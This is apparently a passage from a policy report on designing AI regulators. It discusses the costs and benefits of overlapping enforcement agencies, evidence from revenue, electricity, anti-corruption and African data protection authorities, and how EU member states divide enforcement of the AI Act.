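A new AI regulator may draw political attention away from older agencies. South Africa's parliament was already slow to fill vacancies at its Information Regulator, and a second regulator would give the same legislators more posts to fill and more annual reports to read. Ministers may also lose interest in an older agency once a newer one exists. New York's experience suggests that attention matters, since the city's enforcement department grew after an audit embarrassed it and a new mayor took office, although one case can't separate those causes. A new regulator can also draw attention to older duties. If it publicly refers 200 complaints about lenders to a central bank, the bank will find them harder to ignore. The evidence on political attention is thinner than on the other routes, and it doesn't show whether a new regulator strengthens or weakens enforcement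 of older duties.

Against these losses a government has to set whatever a second agency catches that the first would have missed.

Researchers could test for dilution with the method that Kaplaner and colleagues used, because governments are creating AI bodies in different years. They would count the complaints that each country's data protection authority decided in the five years before and after the AI body was created, and compare the change with countries that had not yet created one. There would be far fewer countries to compare than factories, and a government keen enough to create a regulator might also be generous to its older agencies, which would hide any dilution. Agencies would also need records of how many ordinary cases they closed before the AI regulator existed, or they couldn't tell whether it had reduced that number.

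## Whether overlapping agencies catch more or less

A second agency can catch breaches the first one misses, but overlap can also lead each agency to do less because the other exists. Simple arithmetic shows how large either effect could be, and studies of American banks and companies give some idea of what happens in practice.

### The arithmetic of a second agency

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government can work as insurance, because one agency may succeed where another fails. Suppose banks in one country unlawfully refuse 1,000 loans a year, and the data protection authority catches 30% of the cases. A new AI regulator also has a 30% chance of catching each case, whether or not the authority catches it. Each case then has a 70% chance of escaping each agency and a 49% chance of escaping both (0.7 × 0.7). Together the agencies catch 51%, or 510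 cases instead of the 300 the authority would catch alone.

Those 510 include 90 cases that both agencies catch. If staffing limits each agency to 300 cases, the two could catch as many as 600 by dividing the lenders between them.

A second agency works as insurance only if each agency tries as hard as it would alone. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, explains why they may not. Bringing a case costs money, and an agency that wants a breach punished would rather another agency paid. If only one agency can act, it brings the case, but if two can, each may wait for the other, which economists call free-riding. If each agency in the example relaxes until it catches only 15% of cases, together they catch about 28% (1 − 0.85 × 0.85), fewer than the authority used to catch alone. To match that, each would have to catch just over 16%. The agencies can spend the time they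 save on other duties, but the government has paid for two enforcers and punishes no more lenders than before.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a politician chooses how many agencies to put on one task, knowing that they may not share the politician's aims and can choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help when their aims differ from the politician's, but they help less if even one agency already wants roughly the same thing. On this reasoning, a second enforcer adds less in a country whose data protection authority is eager to pursue lenders than in one whose authority would rather leave them alone. A politician who can take the task away from an idle agency may not need a second one either. The threat of losing the task is probably weak in a country where parliament takes nine months to fill a vacancy, as South Africa's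 did.

Rivalry between overlapping agencies might make them work harder. Gersen notes that a legislature can let two agencies share a subject, see which one builds up expertise, and give the whole subject to that one. But this works only if legislators can see how hard each agency tried. If they see only results, each agency has a reason to slack and blame the other.

### One minister, one court, one budget

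The 51% figure also assumes that the two agencies fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose both answer to a finance minister who protects the lenders responsible for half of the unlawful refusals. If each agency catches none of those refusals and 60% of the rest, each still catches 30% overall. Together they catch 84% of the unprotected half, or 42% of all unlawful refusals. If both agencies depend on complaints, and applicants never learn that a score decided their loan, the second agency may add nothing because both miss the same cases.

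| Arrangement | Unlawful refusals caught |
|---|---|
| The data protection authority alone | 30% |
| Two agencies that divide the lenders between them | Up to 60% |
| Two agencies that fail for unrelated reasons | 51% |
| Two agencies under a minister who protects the same lenders from both | 42% |
| Two agencies that miss exactly the same cases | 30% |
| Two agencies that each relax to 15% | 28% |
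| The authority relaxes to 15%, and the new regulator has no investigators | 15% |

The last row describes a country whose new regulator looks like a working agency but doesn't function as one (isomorphic mimicry). Officials at the data protection authority start forwarding AI complaints to the new regulator, where nobody opens them, and enforcement falls by half.

Overlapping agencies that share a budget lose funding in the same round of cuts. If their cases go to the same court, a judge who distrusts statistical evidence of discrimination will reject it from either agency.

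The same condition applies when agencies pool their judgement instead of their inspectors. Gersen points out that a board drawn from several agencies is a good way to reach correct decisions if its members' errors are uncorrelated. If three agencies are each right in about 70% of cases and err independently, their majority will be right about 78% of the time. If all three rely on the same consultant's report, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as one agency alone.

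### Rules for sharing a case

Overlap is common. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a count cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, and most joint policymaking among agencies is voluntary. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that much of this overlap builds up by accident, as successive legislatures add powers to those already in place. It tends to last because agencies fight to keep their authority and the committees that oversee them don't want to lose it either. Freeman and Rossi therefore consider coordinating agencies more promising than merging them.

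Gersen classifies laws by whether agencies share power over a matter and whether every matter has some agency in charge of it. A law can fail on both counts, with two agencies covering one part of a field and none covering another. This is likely with AI, where five agencies may be able to act on a refused loan while none supervises the letting agency that uses the same software.

The effect of overlap also depends on whether one agency can act alone or all must approve. In the US, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can each bring competition cases. Freeman and Rossi contrast this with laws that require approval from several agencies, which gives each a veto. An AI licence that needed approval from the AI regulator, the data protection authority and the health regulator would give each of them a veto, and corrupt officials would have three approvals to sell instead of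 one.

Freeman and Rossi group the tools for managing overlap into consultation, agreements and joint policymaking. Consultation can be optional or compulsory, and the law can go further by requiring an agency to reply publicly to another's comments or get its consent. The table applies some of these tools, along with lead-agency rules and a power to order enforcement, to the refused loan.

| Tool | How it would work for the loan | How it can fail |
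|---|---|---|
| Lead-agency rule | The banking supervisor takes every case about a lender, and other agencies send it what they know | The supervisor does nothing, and nobody else may act |
| Binding agreement | The data protection authority and the AI regulator sign a document on who does what, and by when | Nobody can make them keep to it |
| Joint rules | Both agencies publish one set of requirements for scoring systems | They spend years agreeing on the wording |
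| Duty to consult | The AI regulator asks for the authority's opinion before it decides | The authority never answers |
| Power to order enforcement | A council of agencies tells the banking supervisor to bring the case | Voters can't tell whom to blame for the result |

American financial law includes a power to order enforcement. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council from the heads of existing agencies. The council can, by majority vote, require a supervisor to act against certain companies that the financial system depends on. This directly addresses free-riding, but Gersen warns that it blurs which institution is responsible for what.

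Agencies find it easier to sign agreements than to make them work. About 15 federal agencies deal with American food safety, and according to a 2010 newspaper report that Freeman and Rossi cite, there were 71 agreements among agencies in the field. In 2008, Congress's auditors had concluded that coordination was ineffective and oversight inconsistent.

The EU's highest court set out a more practical duty to consult in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that a competition authority may examine whether a company has broken data protection law, but must consult the data protection authority when in doubt and can't contradict that authority's existing decisions. If the data protection authority doesn't object, or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can go ahead. This time limit would matter most where agencies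 are overloaded, because without it one agency's backlog would delay the other's cases.

### Two supervisors and one bank

American banking is an unusually good test of what a second agency adds. Many banks have a state licence and are overseen by both the state's banking department and a federal supervisor. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining most of the healthy ones, every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same standards and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state one to arrive when a bank is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, could therefore compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

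Federal supervisors were consistently stricter. They made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. After federal examinations, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending grew no more slowly.

This gives Landau some support, since one agency caught problems that the other had let pass. But the lenient agency also weakened the strict one. A country that adds a lax AI regulator to a strict data protection authority should expect the same if either can reverse or pre-empt the other's decisions.

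Both supervisors had overseen each bank in every period before they began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that switched to alternating supervision with similar federally licensed banks that did not, over the two years before and after the change. The banks that switched got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans, held slightly less capital and had lower overheads. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that taking turns saved money but made supervision more lenient. But the change also halved the stricter supervisor's visits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having two supervisors at once from the effect of having the strict one every year.

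State supervisors were more lenient when their state's economy was weak. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference), the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider, probably because tough supervision can reduce local jobs and lending. The gap was also wider in states that spent a smaller share of their budget on training examiners, and in states with fewer experienced examiners. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock doubt that training does much for weak agencies. These findings are modest evidence against that view, though they come from American states with long-established banking departments. The number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference, and differences in corruption among the states did not explain the gap.

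The leniency may have harmed banks. A bank whose two supervisors' ratings had differed by one standard deviation more in the past was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later, though Agarwal and colleagues warn that they can't prove the lenient ratings caused it.

Federal bank examiners had different incentives from state examiners, because a federal agency loses little if one state's banks shrink. An AI regulator and a data protection authority that both report to a minister who wants AI investment would have the same reason to be lenient, so the second agency would add much less than the federal supervisors did.

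### What overlap costs companies

Agencies that share a subject also impose costs on the companies they regulate. To study these costs, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules, proposals and notices, into 100 topics, starting from 1994. They then calculated how evenly agencies had shared the writing on each topic. If one agency wrote 75% of the words on a topic and another wrote 25%, the topic scores 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. A score near 1 means that many agencies shared the writing. To score each company for each year, they weighted the topic scores by how much space each topic took up in the company's annual report.

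When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its overheads the next year were higher by about 1% of its assets, or about $1 million for a company with assets of $100 million. Its productivity and profits were lower, its sales grew more slowly, and fewer new companies entered its industry. Small companies also became more likely to leave, according to the published version by Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2025), which covers 60,573 company-years.

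Inconsistent requirements did more harm than repeated ones. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller for companies that dealt mostly with topics on which agencies usually wrote documents together. Joint rules seem to help, but most of the cost remains.

The study measures expense, not breaches caught. Some of the extra overheads may have paid for lawyers and engineers who prevented harm, and a company under a single agency that never enforces anything would have very low costs. The sample also consists of listed American companies. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that contractors on public-private partnerships in China had higher compliance costs where government bodies duplicated one another more.

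Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that companies regulated by more agencies spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they didn't know which agency to lobby. Freeman and Rossi mention protection against capture as a possible reason for overlap, so a dedicated AI regulator that shares its subject with older agencies may be harder to capture than one that works alone.

The published study links promotions in federal agencies to expansion into topics outside an agency's main expertise. If agencies elsewhere reward staff similarly, officials have much more reason to publish guidance on AI than to investigate a refused loan. Companies could then face two sets of rules, while rejected applicants could find that neither agency will take their case.

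### Data protection and AI authorities

The most likely overlap in AI enforcement is between the data protection authority and whichever body enforces the AI law, because so many AI systems that affect individuals use personal data. A lender that can't explain its scoring system to an applicant may break privacy law. If it can't explain the system because it kept no documentation, it may also break the AI law, and both agencies can then investigate the same failure.

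Companies worry about being fined twice for the same conduct. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of bpost, the Belgian postal company, which the postal regulator had fined €2.3 million and the competition authority €37.4 million over the same pricing system. The court allowed a second penalty if the law makes the double liability foreseeable, the agencies coordinate and act close together in time, and the total fits the seriousness of the conduct. The EU's AI Act similarly requires an authority setting a fine to consider any fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

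Two agencies that rarely fine anyone will seldom fine the same company, so double penalties are a small risk in a country with weak enforcement. A rule against double penalties could do more harm than the penalties themselves. For example, a lender could settle for a token sum with the friendlier agency, then argue that the other can no longer act. The legislature could prevent this by making a settlement bind the second agency only if that agency had notice and a chance to object.

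Forum shopping, in which a company chooses its regulator, has a long history in American banking. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a savings institution, which moved it away from supervisors who had begun to question its property valuations and some of its loans. Agarwal and colleagues found a link between where banks chose to move and how lenient each state's supervisors were. An AI company usually can't switch regulators by changing its licence, but it could ask the more relaxed of two agencies for written advice and later use it as a defence against the other. Joint guidance from both agencies would make this harder.

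Applicants can also choose between agencies, which makes overlap an advantage for them. Someone whose complaint has sat with the data protection authority for a year can take it to the AI regulator. In the Finnish credit case, two ombudsmen applied different laws and so corrected different faults. Neither could have done the other's job, so this kind of overlap is less prone to free-riding than overlap between agencies with identical powers.

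Overlapping agencies can also each leave a complaint to the others. Suppose an applicant complains that an algorithm refused her a loan because of where she was born. The data protection authority can classify this as an AI matter, the AI regulator as discrimination, and the equality commission as banking. Kenya's central bank and its proposed AI commissioner could similarly leave cases to each other. One remedy is a rule that the agency which receives a complaint keeps it until another agency accepts it in writing. The applicant then has one office to follow up with, and the rule needs no new staff.

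### Which findings apply where agencies are weak

The calculation behind 51% applies anywhere, and it shows a larger proportional gain from a second agency when both are weak, provided they work independently. If each catches 3% of breaches, together they catch 5.9%, nearly double, because they rarely pursue the same case. But small agencies that depend on newspaper stories for their cases will often choose the same scandal. If both spend the year on one famous lender, the second adds almost nothing.

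Free-riding is probably worse in weak states. An overloaded agency already practises policy triage, and a new AI regulator, even an ineffective one, gives it a defensible reason to drop a complaint that would take twice the resources of an ordinary one. No study here measures this effect directly, so any prediction of how far enforcement would fall is a guess.

The results on bank supervision depend on capable agencies. Both supervisors had trained examiners, a common rating scale and a legal timetable that they kept to. If a country's banking supervisor has never examined a scoring system, a second agency has no ratings to correct. The influence of local pressure should still carry over, and it is likely to be at least as strong on an official whom a minister can dismiss.

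Splitting regulation among agencies may do less harm in weak states, because agencies that publish few rules can't contradict one another much. But any harm would fall hardest on small lenders and local software firms. Two agencies can most easily write joint requirements before either has published its own, and doing so also spares their small legal teams duplicate work.

Tools for sharing cases need someone to enforce them. In the United States, the president can order most agencies to cooperate, and courts settle disputes over their powers. A country without either should prefer rules that work automatically. For instance, the law could name the banking supervisor as lead agency for lenders but let the data protection authority take over any complaint that the supervisor hadn't opened within 90 days. The two agencies would seldom duplicate work, and the supervisor couldn't block a case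 by failing to act. The authority would still need its own investigators, because it couldn't use this power if it lacked the staff to open the cases it already had.

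## How new agencies have performed in weak states

Supporters of a dedicated AI regulator hope that a new body can work better than the state around it because it starts without the old pay scales, staff and habits. Governments have tried this in other fields by moving tax collection out of finance ministries, giving independent regulators a say over electricity prices, and setting up anti-corruption commissions. More recently, they have created data protection authorities, whose work is closest to regulating AI.

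### Tax authorities outside the ministry

From around 1990, many African governments moved tax collection from the finance ministry to a semi-autonomous revenue authority, a separate agency that collects both taxes and customs duties. Reformers expected taxpayers to trust an agency that politicians couldn't direct, and they expected it to work better if it could set its own pay and dismiss bad staff. Some authorities could keep a percentage of what they collected. Supporters of an AI regulator make similar arguments, and tax is a favourable test of those arguments because anyone can see how much money comes in.

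Dom (2018), in *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa*, compared 46 countries between 1980 and 2015, 21 of which created such an authority. Dom first used a method like that of earlier studies, comparing each country's revenue before and after the change while allowing for trends common to all countries, and found a revenue gain of about 9%. For a country that collected the average 14.5% of GDP, the gain in the first two years was worth about 1.3% of GDP.

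But revenue had typically dipped about four years before an authority opened, and then recovered. Dom's preferred explanation is that the shortfall prompted the reform. A revenue crisis gives donors and reformers an opening, and a new agency takes several years to set up. If a country normally collects 14.5% of GDP but collects 13% in four of the ten years before its authority opens, its average for those ten years is 13.9%. If the country then collects 14.5% every year, the authority appears to have raised revenue by 0.6% of GDP even though it has changed nothing.

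Dom removed this effect by holding each country's revenue in the previous year constant. The estimated gain fell from about 9% to 1.1%, with a margin of error of roughly −3% to +5%. A second method, which let the effect differ between countries, gave almost the same result. For a third, Dom used the fact that Britain promoted these authorities and France did not to isolate those that existed because of British influence rather than a revenue crisis. That estimate was slightly negative but so imprecise that it adds little. In a shorter version for policymakers, Dom also reports no effect on corruption or on how much revenue varied from year to year.

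The authorities may still have achieved something. The 1.1% is a gain over what the previous year's revenue would predict, and about 78% of any gain carries over into the next year. If an authority added 1.1% every year, the total would build up to about 5%, although the margin of error would grow in proportion. The average may also combine good authorities with bad ones, and Dom had no data on how independent each one was in practice.

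Uganda's tax authority looked successful for its first five years but did badly afterwards. According to the economist Odd-Helge Fjeldstad, tax revenue rose from about 7% of GDP when the authority opened in 1991 to about 12% five years later, then stagnated as corruption and political interference returned.

Anyone who evaluates a new AI regulator could make the same mistake as the earlier tax studies. Governments often create regulators after a scandal, when enforcement is unusually poor and would probably recover somewhat anyway. A fair comparison needs several years of records from before the scandal.

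### Electricity regulators

The evidence on electricity is more encouraging. Cubbin and Stern (2006) studied 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001 and scored each on whether it had an electricity regulation law, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding for the regulator from licence fees, and freedom to pay the regulator's staff outside civil service scales. Countries with higher scores had significantly more generating capacity per person, and the effect kept growing for more than ten years.

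The likely reason is that a company needs decades of sales to recover the cost of a power station, and a government can force prices down once the station is built. Investors have more confidence in a country where an independent regulator sets prices by published rules.

Better-run states may be more likely to create regulators. Cubbin and Stern guarded against this by comparing each country with its own past, which rules out fixed differences between countries, and by allowing for political risk. But a reforming government might open a regulator, end subsidies and invite foreign investors all within two years, and a study of this kind can't easily show which of these changes led to the new power stations.

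Later studies disagree. Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2008) found in 36 developing and transitional countries that neither regulation nor privatisation brought obvious gains on its own, while competition did. Andres, Guasch and Lopez Azumendi (2008) found that Latin American electricity companies, public and private, performed better where a regulatory agency existed, and that the benefit grew as the agency gained experience. The study closest to the problem of weak states, Imam, Jamasb and Llorca (2019), found across 47 sub-Saharan countries that corruption did less damage to the electricity sector where there was an independent regulator.

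Investors in a power station want the electricity regulator to succeed because it protects them from the government, but a lender with a faulty scoring system would be happy for the AI regulator to fail. Electricity regulators also deal with a few licensed companies whose output they can meter. The most useful finding for AI is probably that the benefits took more than ten years to build up, since many governments would lose patience long before then.

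### Anti-corruption agencies

Singapore and Hong Kong are the usual models for an anti-corruption agency. In both cities the police used to investigate corruption, and some officers were corrupt themselves. In 1951 detectives in Singapore helped steal a large shipment of opium. The next year the colonial government created the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau outside the police. Hong Kong set up its Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974, after Peter Godber, a senior police officer under investigation, fled to Britain. The commission brought him back for trial, and he went to prison.

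In Hong Kong and Singapore, a new body succeeded where the old one had failed, but neither city was a weak state in every respect. Their courts worked and their governments could pay for the agencies. Hong Kong's commission now has well over 1,000 staff for about 7.5 million people. Singapore's bureau answers to the prime minister's office, and the governor of Hong Kong didn't need votes or donations from anyone the commission might investigate. Even so, he had to grant a partial amnesty for older offences after police officers attacked the commission's offices in 1977.

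Many countries have since copied these agencies, usually without the same results. Kenya's High Court ruled the country's anti-corruption authority unconstitutional in 2000, about three years after its creation. Other agencies got into trouble because they were effective:

- Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission won a conviction against a former national police chief. In December 2007 it charged James Ibori, a powerful former state governor, and within weeks the government removed the commission's head, Nuhu Ribadu, by sending him on a training course.
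- South Africa's parliament abolished the Scorpions, an elite investigation unit, after they had pursued Jacob Zuma, who became president in 2009.
- Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission convicted ministers and members of parliament. A 2019 law turned its staff into civil servants, and more than 50 of them lost their jobs in 2021 after a compulsory civics test.

Doig, Watt and Williams (2007), who studied anti-corruption commissions in five African countries, put more of the blame on expectations and funding. Donors and governments wanted corruption to fall quickly while the commissions were still hiring and writing their procedures, and funding came in short cycles.

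Knowing who can dismiss an agency's head and who controls its payroll helps explain how the agency performs. In Nigeria and Indonesia, politicians used those powers to weaken the agency. The usual explanation for success, "political will", is less useful because it is often circular, with observers inferring the will from the success.

An AI regulator would seldom send politicians to prison, so they would have less reason to destroy it. But government departments use scoring and facial recognition systems too, and a regulator that investigates them will make enemies inside the state.

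### African data protection authorities

Data protection authorities are the closest precedent for AI regulators, and some have already acted on AI. According to IAPP, Morocco imposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, and in 2023 Senegal's authority refused a company's request to use it to monitor employees. That year, Kenya's authority suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises.

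#### From law to working office

By April 2026, 44 African countries had a data protection law and 37 had a working authority, according to *Data Governance Across Africa* (CIPIT, 2026), a survey of 54 countries by a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya. *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws* (Akintaro, 2026) reports a count by the payments company Yellow Card, which found 45 laws and 39 authorities. On either count, roughly one in seven countries with a law has no working authority. Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi passed their laws only between June 2025 and January 2026, according to TechEconomy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*.

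Some countries have waited years for a working data protection regulator. Lesotho passed its law in 2011 and had still not appointed a commission by March 2026, according to *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026), an article by the South African think tank Cenfri. South Africa's law dates from 2013, but its regulator couldn't enforce it until July 2021. Kenya opened its office in November 2020, only a year after passing its law.

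*Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*, by Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson, draws on a roundtable and interviews with regulators and campaigners in Africa and Latin America. One African regulator recalled starting with five members, a budget of about $3.5 million and no staff. The five could not afford consultants, so they visited regulators in Canada, Britain and Germany and designed the organisation themselves. New authorities also have to investigate complaints while they are still recruiting investigators. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson also quote a policy worker who described laws that outsiders had drafted and governments had passed to obtain aid, with no budget for enforcement.

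#### Kenya's accounts

Of these authorities, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has the most detailed public accounts. Its budget more than tripled in two years, from 270 million shillings in 2022/23 (The Star, *Low funding, enforcement impeding Kenya's data control*, 2024) to 860.3 million shillings, about $6.7 million, in the year to June 2025 (Office of the Auditor-General, *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*). This is good evidence that a new agency can win money from a poor state. The auditors counted two employees with disabilities as about 2% of the workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 100 for a country of more than 50 million people.

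In the same year, the office received 2,071 complaints and reported resolving 1,988 of them. It made 101 formal determinations, about one for every 20 complaints. Some complaints must have fallen outside its remit or ended in a settlement, so the low share doesn't show that the office neglected the rest. But it evidently counts many complaints as resolved without ruling on whether someone broke the law. The office also issued seven penalty notices, although a table elsewhere in its report lists 20. It collected 754,454 shillings (about $5,800) in fines and penalties, enough to fund its work for about eight hours.

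Few complaints had led to penalties in earlier years either. By January 2026 the office had received 9,061 complaints and issued 20 penalty notices, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It had also issued 184 compensation orders, which require an organisation to pay the person it wronged. *Ferdinand Omanyala Among Those Awarded Millions Over Privacy Breaches* (Olage, 2026) reports that these were worth more than 30 million shillings in 2025, though that is the amount ordered, not the amount paid. For a borrower whose lender misused her data, compensation matters more than a fine that goes to the state. An AI regulator in a poor country could copy this power, because it gives people a reason to complain.

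Even small penalties can end up in court. In November 2026, a furniture company was contesting a fine of 250,000 shillings (about $1,900) for sending a man marketing messages without his consent (Bwana, *Furniture firm challenges Sh250,000 fine over unsolicited marketing messages*).

#### South Africa and Nigeria

South Africa's Information Regulator has imposed about R10.8 million in fines for mishandling personal data and collected R200,000, or about 2%, based on figures in *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Two disputed fines on government departments account for most of the total. The regulator's chair, Pansy Tlakula, blames the law's grace period. A public body that breaks the rules gets time to put things right, and the regulator can't fine it if it does. Those that refuse to comply can go to court.

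The regulator's workload keeps growing. By the end of August 2026 it had received more than 8,000 reports of data breaches since it began, including 1,220 in the previous five months, according to *InfoReg concerned by 'alarming' rate of data breaches* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Tlakula expected more than 3,000 reports for the financial year.

Nigeria's data protection commission, created by a 2023 law, reported 41,000 audit filings and registrations in 2026, up from 630 in its first year. Its head said this was less than 5% of what it expected, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. The commission still plans to regulate AI as well. It has shown it can pursue a large company by fining the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). WeeTracker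 also describes Uganda's first criminal conviction under its data law, in July 2025, which sent a director of a digital lender to prison for using personal data without consent.

| Country | Year of law | When enforcement could begin | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 2019 | Office opened in November 2020 | 20 penalty notices from 9,061 complaints |
| South Africa | 2013 | Powers took effect in July 2021 | About 2% of the value of fines collected |
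| Nigeria | 2023 | The law created the commission | Less than 5% of expected filings received |
| Lesotho | 2011 | No commission by March 2026 | None |

These authorities do work that nobody did before. Before 2020, for example, no Kenyan office was responsible for ordering compensation for misused data, and nothing in the accounts suggests that an older agency would have taken this on. But the authorities have been much better at registering companies and answering complaints than at penalising anyone powerful. They also took years to get this far, although their subject is narrower than AI.

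### Pockets of effectiveness

Political scientists use the term "pockets of effectiveness" for public bodies that work well in states where most do not. A well-known example is Nigeria's food and drug agency, which campaigned vigorously against counterfeit medicines under Dora Akunyili, its head from 2001. Researchers have studied such bodies for decades to find out what protects them from the problems of the state around them.

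Grindle (1997) compared 29 organisations in six developing countries. The good performers had a strong sense of mission, and their managers usually had some freedom over whom to hire and promote. McDonnell (2020), in *Patchwork Leviathan*, studied effective offices inside the Ghanaian state. These offices had gathered enough capable, like-minded officials to keep up their own working habits, which a single good official in a bad office could seldom do.

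Hickey and colleagues (2023) studied finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia, and found that their performance depended heavily on how much the country's leaders needed them. For example, a president who needs a loan from the International Monetary Fund has good reason to keep competent people in the central bank.

Four conditions come up repeatedly in this research and in the histories of the agencies above: a political backer, revenue that ministers don't control, a task with measurable results, and control over hiring.

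| Condition | Revenue authority | Electricity regulator | Anti-corruption commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political backer | Government needs the money | Government needs investors | Often lost when a case reaches an ally |
| Own revenue | Sometimes a share of collections | Often licence fees | Rare |
| Measurable task | Tax collected | Power supplied and its price | Hard, because bribery is secret |
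| Control of hiring | Usually, on paper | Often | Varies, and politicians can remove it |

Researchers have mostly looked for what successful bodies have in common, so their work doesn't show how many failed bodies had the same features. Dom's study partly fills this gap because it covers every revenue authority in its sample, successful or not. These authorities had a measurable task and, at least on paper, control over hiring, but on average they did no better than ministries. Either those two conditions aren't enough, or many authorities had them only in law. The electricity studies give some support to the list of shared features, because Cubbin and Stern's score included licence-fee funding and freedom over pay.

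### An AI regulator under the same conditions

Many leaders want to be seen launching an AI regulator, but few depend on what it does afterwards. If it stopped work for a year, the government would lose no revenue and few voters would notice. Foreign trading partners could supply some of the pressure to keep it working, as they did for data protection. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers good enough, which gave governments a commercial reason to set up data protection authorities. No similar reward exists yet for supervising scoring systems well, so political backing would have to come from inside the country.

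A change of leadership shows whether support for an agency extends beyond one person. In November 2026, shortly before the single six-year term of Kenya's first data commissioner ended, the president nominated Lydia Chelagat as her successor. Parliament still had to approve the nomination, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Nominates New Data Privacy Chief* (2026). South Africa's parliament, by contrast, was slow to fill vacancies at the country's regulator.

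Fees can probably pay for only a small part of an AI regulator's budget. Kenya's data office took in 57.2 million shillings in registration fees in 2024/25, about 7% of its budget. The government provided nearly all the rest, and the treasury released it late. An AI regulator with a similar budget and 500 registered companies would have to charge each of them about 1.7 million shillings (about $13,000) a year to cover its costs. Banks and telecoms companies could afford that, but a small software firm could not. A levy that rises with turnover would be fairer, but it would leave the regulator dependent on a few large companies.

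Fines are a worse source of income. They arrive late, if at all, and an agency that depends on them has a reason to pursue whoever pays most easily. Inflation can also erode their value. Argentina's data protection law of 2000 set a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos, then worth $100,000. Eduardo Bertoni, who later ran the country's data protection authority, writes in a foreword to Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's report that the maximum's value had fallen to barely $500. A new law could avoid this by setting fees and fines as a share of turnover or linking them to prices.

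Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) plans to raise more of its own money. Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* puts the cost of the office's five-year plan at 12.6 billion shillings, of which 3.7 billion has yet to be found. The plan would cost about 2.5 billion a year, nearly three times the 2024/25 budget, and a year's fees at the present level would not cover one month of it. The country's proposed AI commissioner would need funding from the same treasury.

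Of these conditions, an AI regulator does worst on having a measurable task. A revenue authority can compare this month's receipts with last month's, but an AI regulator can't count the loan refusals prevented by fixing a faulty system. A rise in complaints may mean that more systems are failing or that more people have heard of the regulator. Officials therefore tend to count what they can, such as registrations and guidance notes. In 2024/25, Kenya's data office published eight guidance notes against a target of four, but it missed its target for audits.

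Starting with a narrower job, such as overseeing digital lenders, would help the regulator. It could then report how many lenders gave honest reasons for refusing a loan and how many gave the same answer to paired test applications, and a newspaper could check both figures. No comparable figure exists for the most capable models, where the aim is to prevent rare disasters.

A legislature can give a new regulator control of hiring in its founding law, by exempting it from civil service pay scales and letting it choose its own staff. The regulator may still lose those staff. Kenya's data office lists the loss of staff to industry among its main risks. A later parliament can also take the exemption away, as happened to Indonesia's anti-corruption commission.

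McDonnell's research suggests a cheaper protection. Eight specialists who work together and choose the ninth themselves are more likely to keep up their standards than eight who each join a different ministry. This supports pooling scarce experts, but they could be pooled inside an existing agency. A central bank often has a president who needs it, its own income and control over its pay, so an AI unit there would start with three of the four conditions. The unit would have to stay close to finance, though, because the bank's leadership would care little about AI in hospitals or hiring and would stop backing it.

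The studies of effective agencies include less about how much leverage a regulator has over the companies it supervises, which is a further problem. A revenue authority can stop goods at the port, and an electricity regulator deals with companies whose power stations can't leave the country. Many AI suppliers have no office or equipment in the countries where people use their products. Kenya's outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, described negotiations with foreign technology companies as "lopsided" because the country relies on their infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Worldcoin was easier to stop because it had to scan people's eyes in person. A new AI regulator would have similar leverage over banks, employers and hospitals that use AI in its country, but much less over the companies that build the models.

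## How European countries have divided AI Act enforcement

All 27 EU member states must enforce the same AI Act, but each chooses who does it. Comparing them is therefore a better way to judge which regulator design works best than comparing revenue authorities and data protection offices in poorer countries, which work under different laws. Most member states are rich and have regulated banks and medicines for decades, so weak enforcement capacity can't fully explain their difficulties enforcing the Act.

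### What the Act leaves to each country

Each country has to appoint two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems, handles complaints and imposes penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the outside firms that check some high-risk systems before sale. Governments also had to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen. These bodies can demand the documents that companies keep under the Act.

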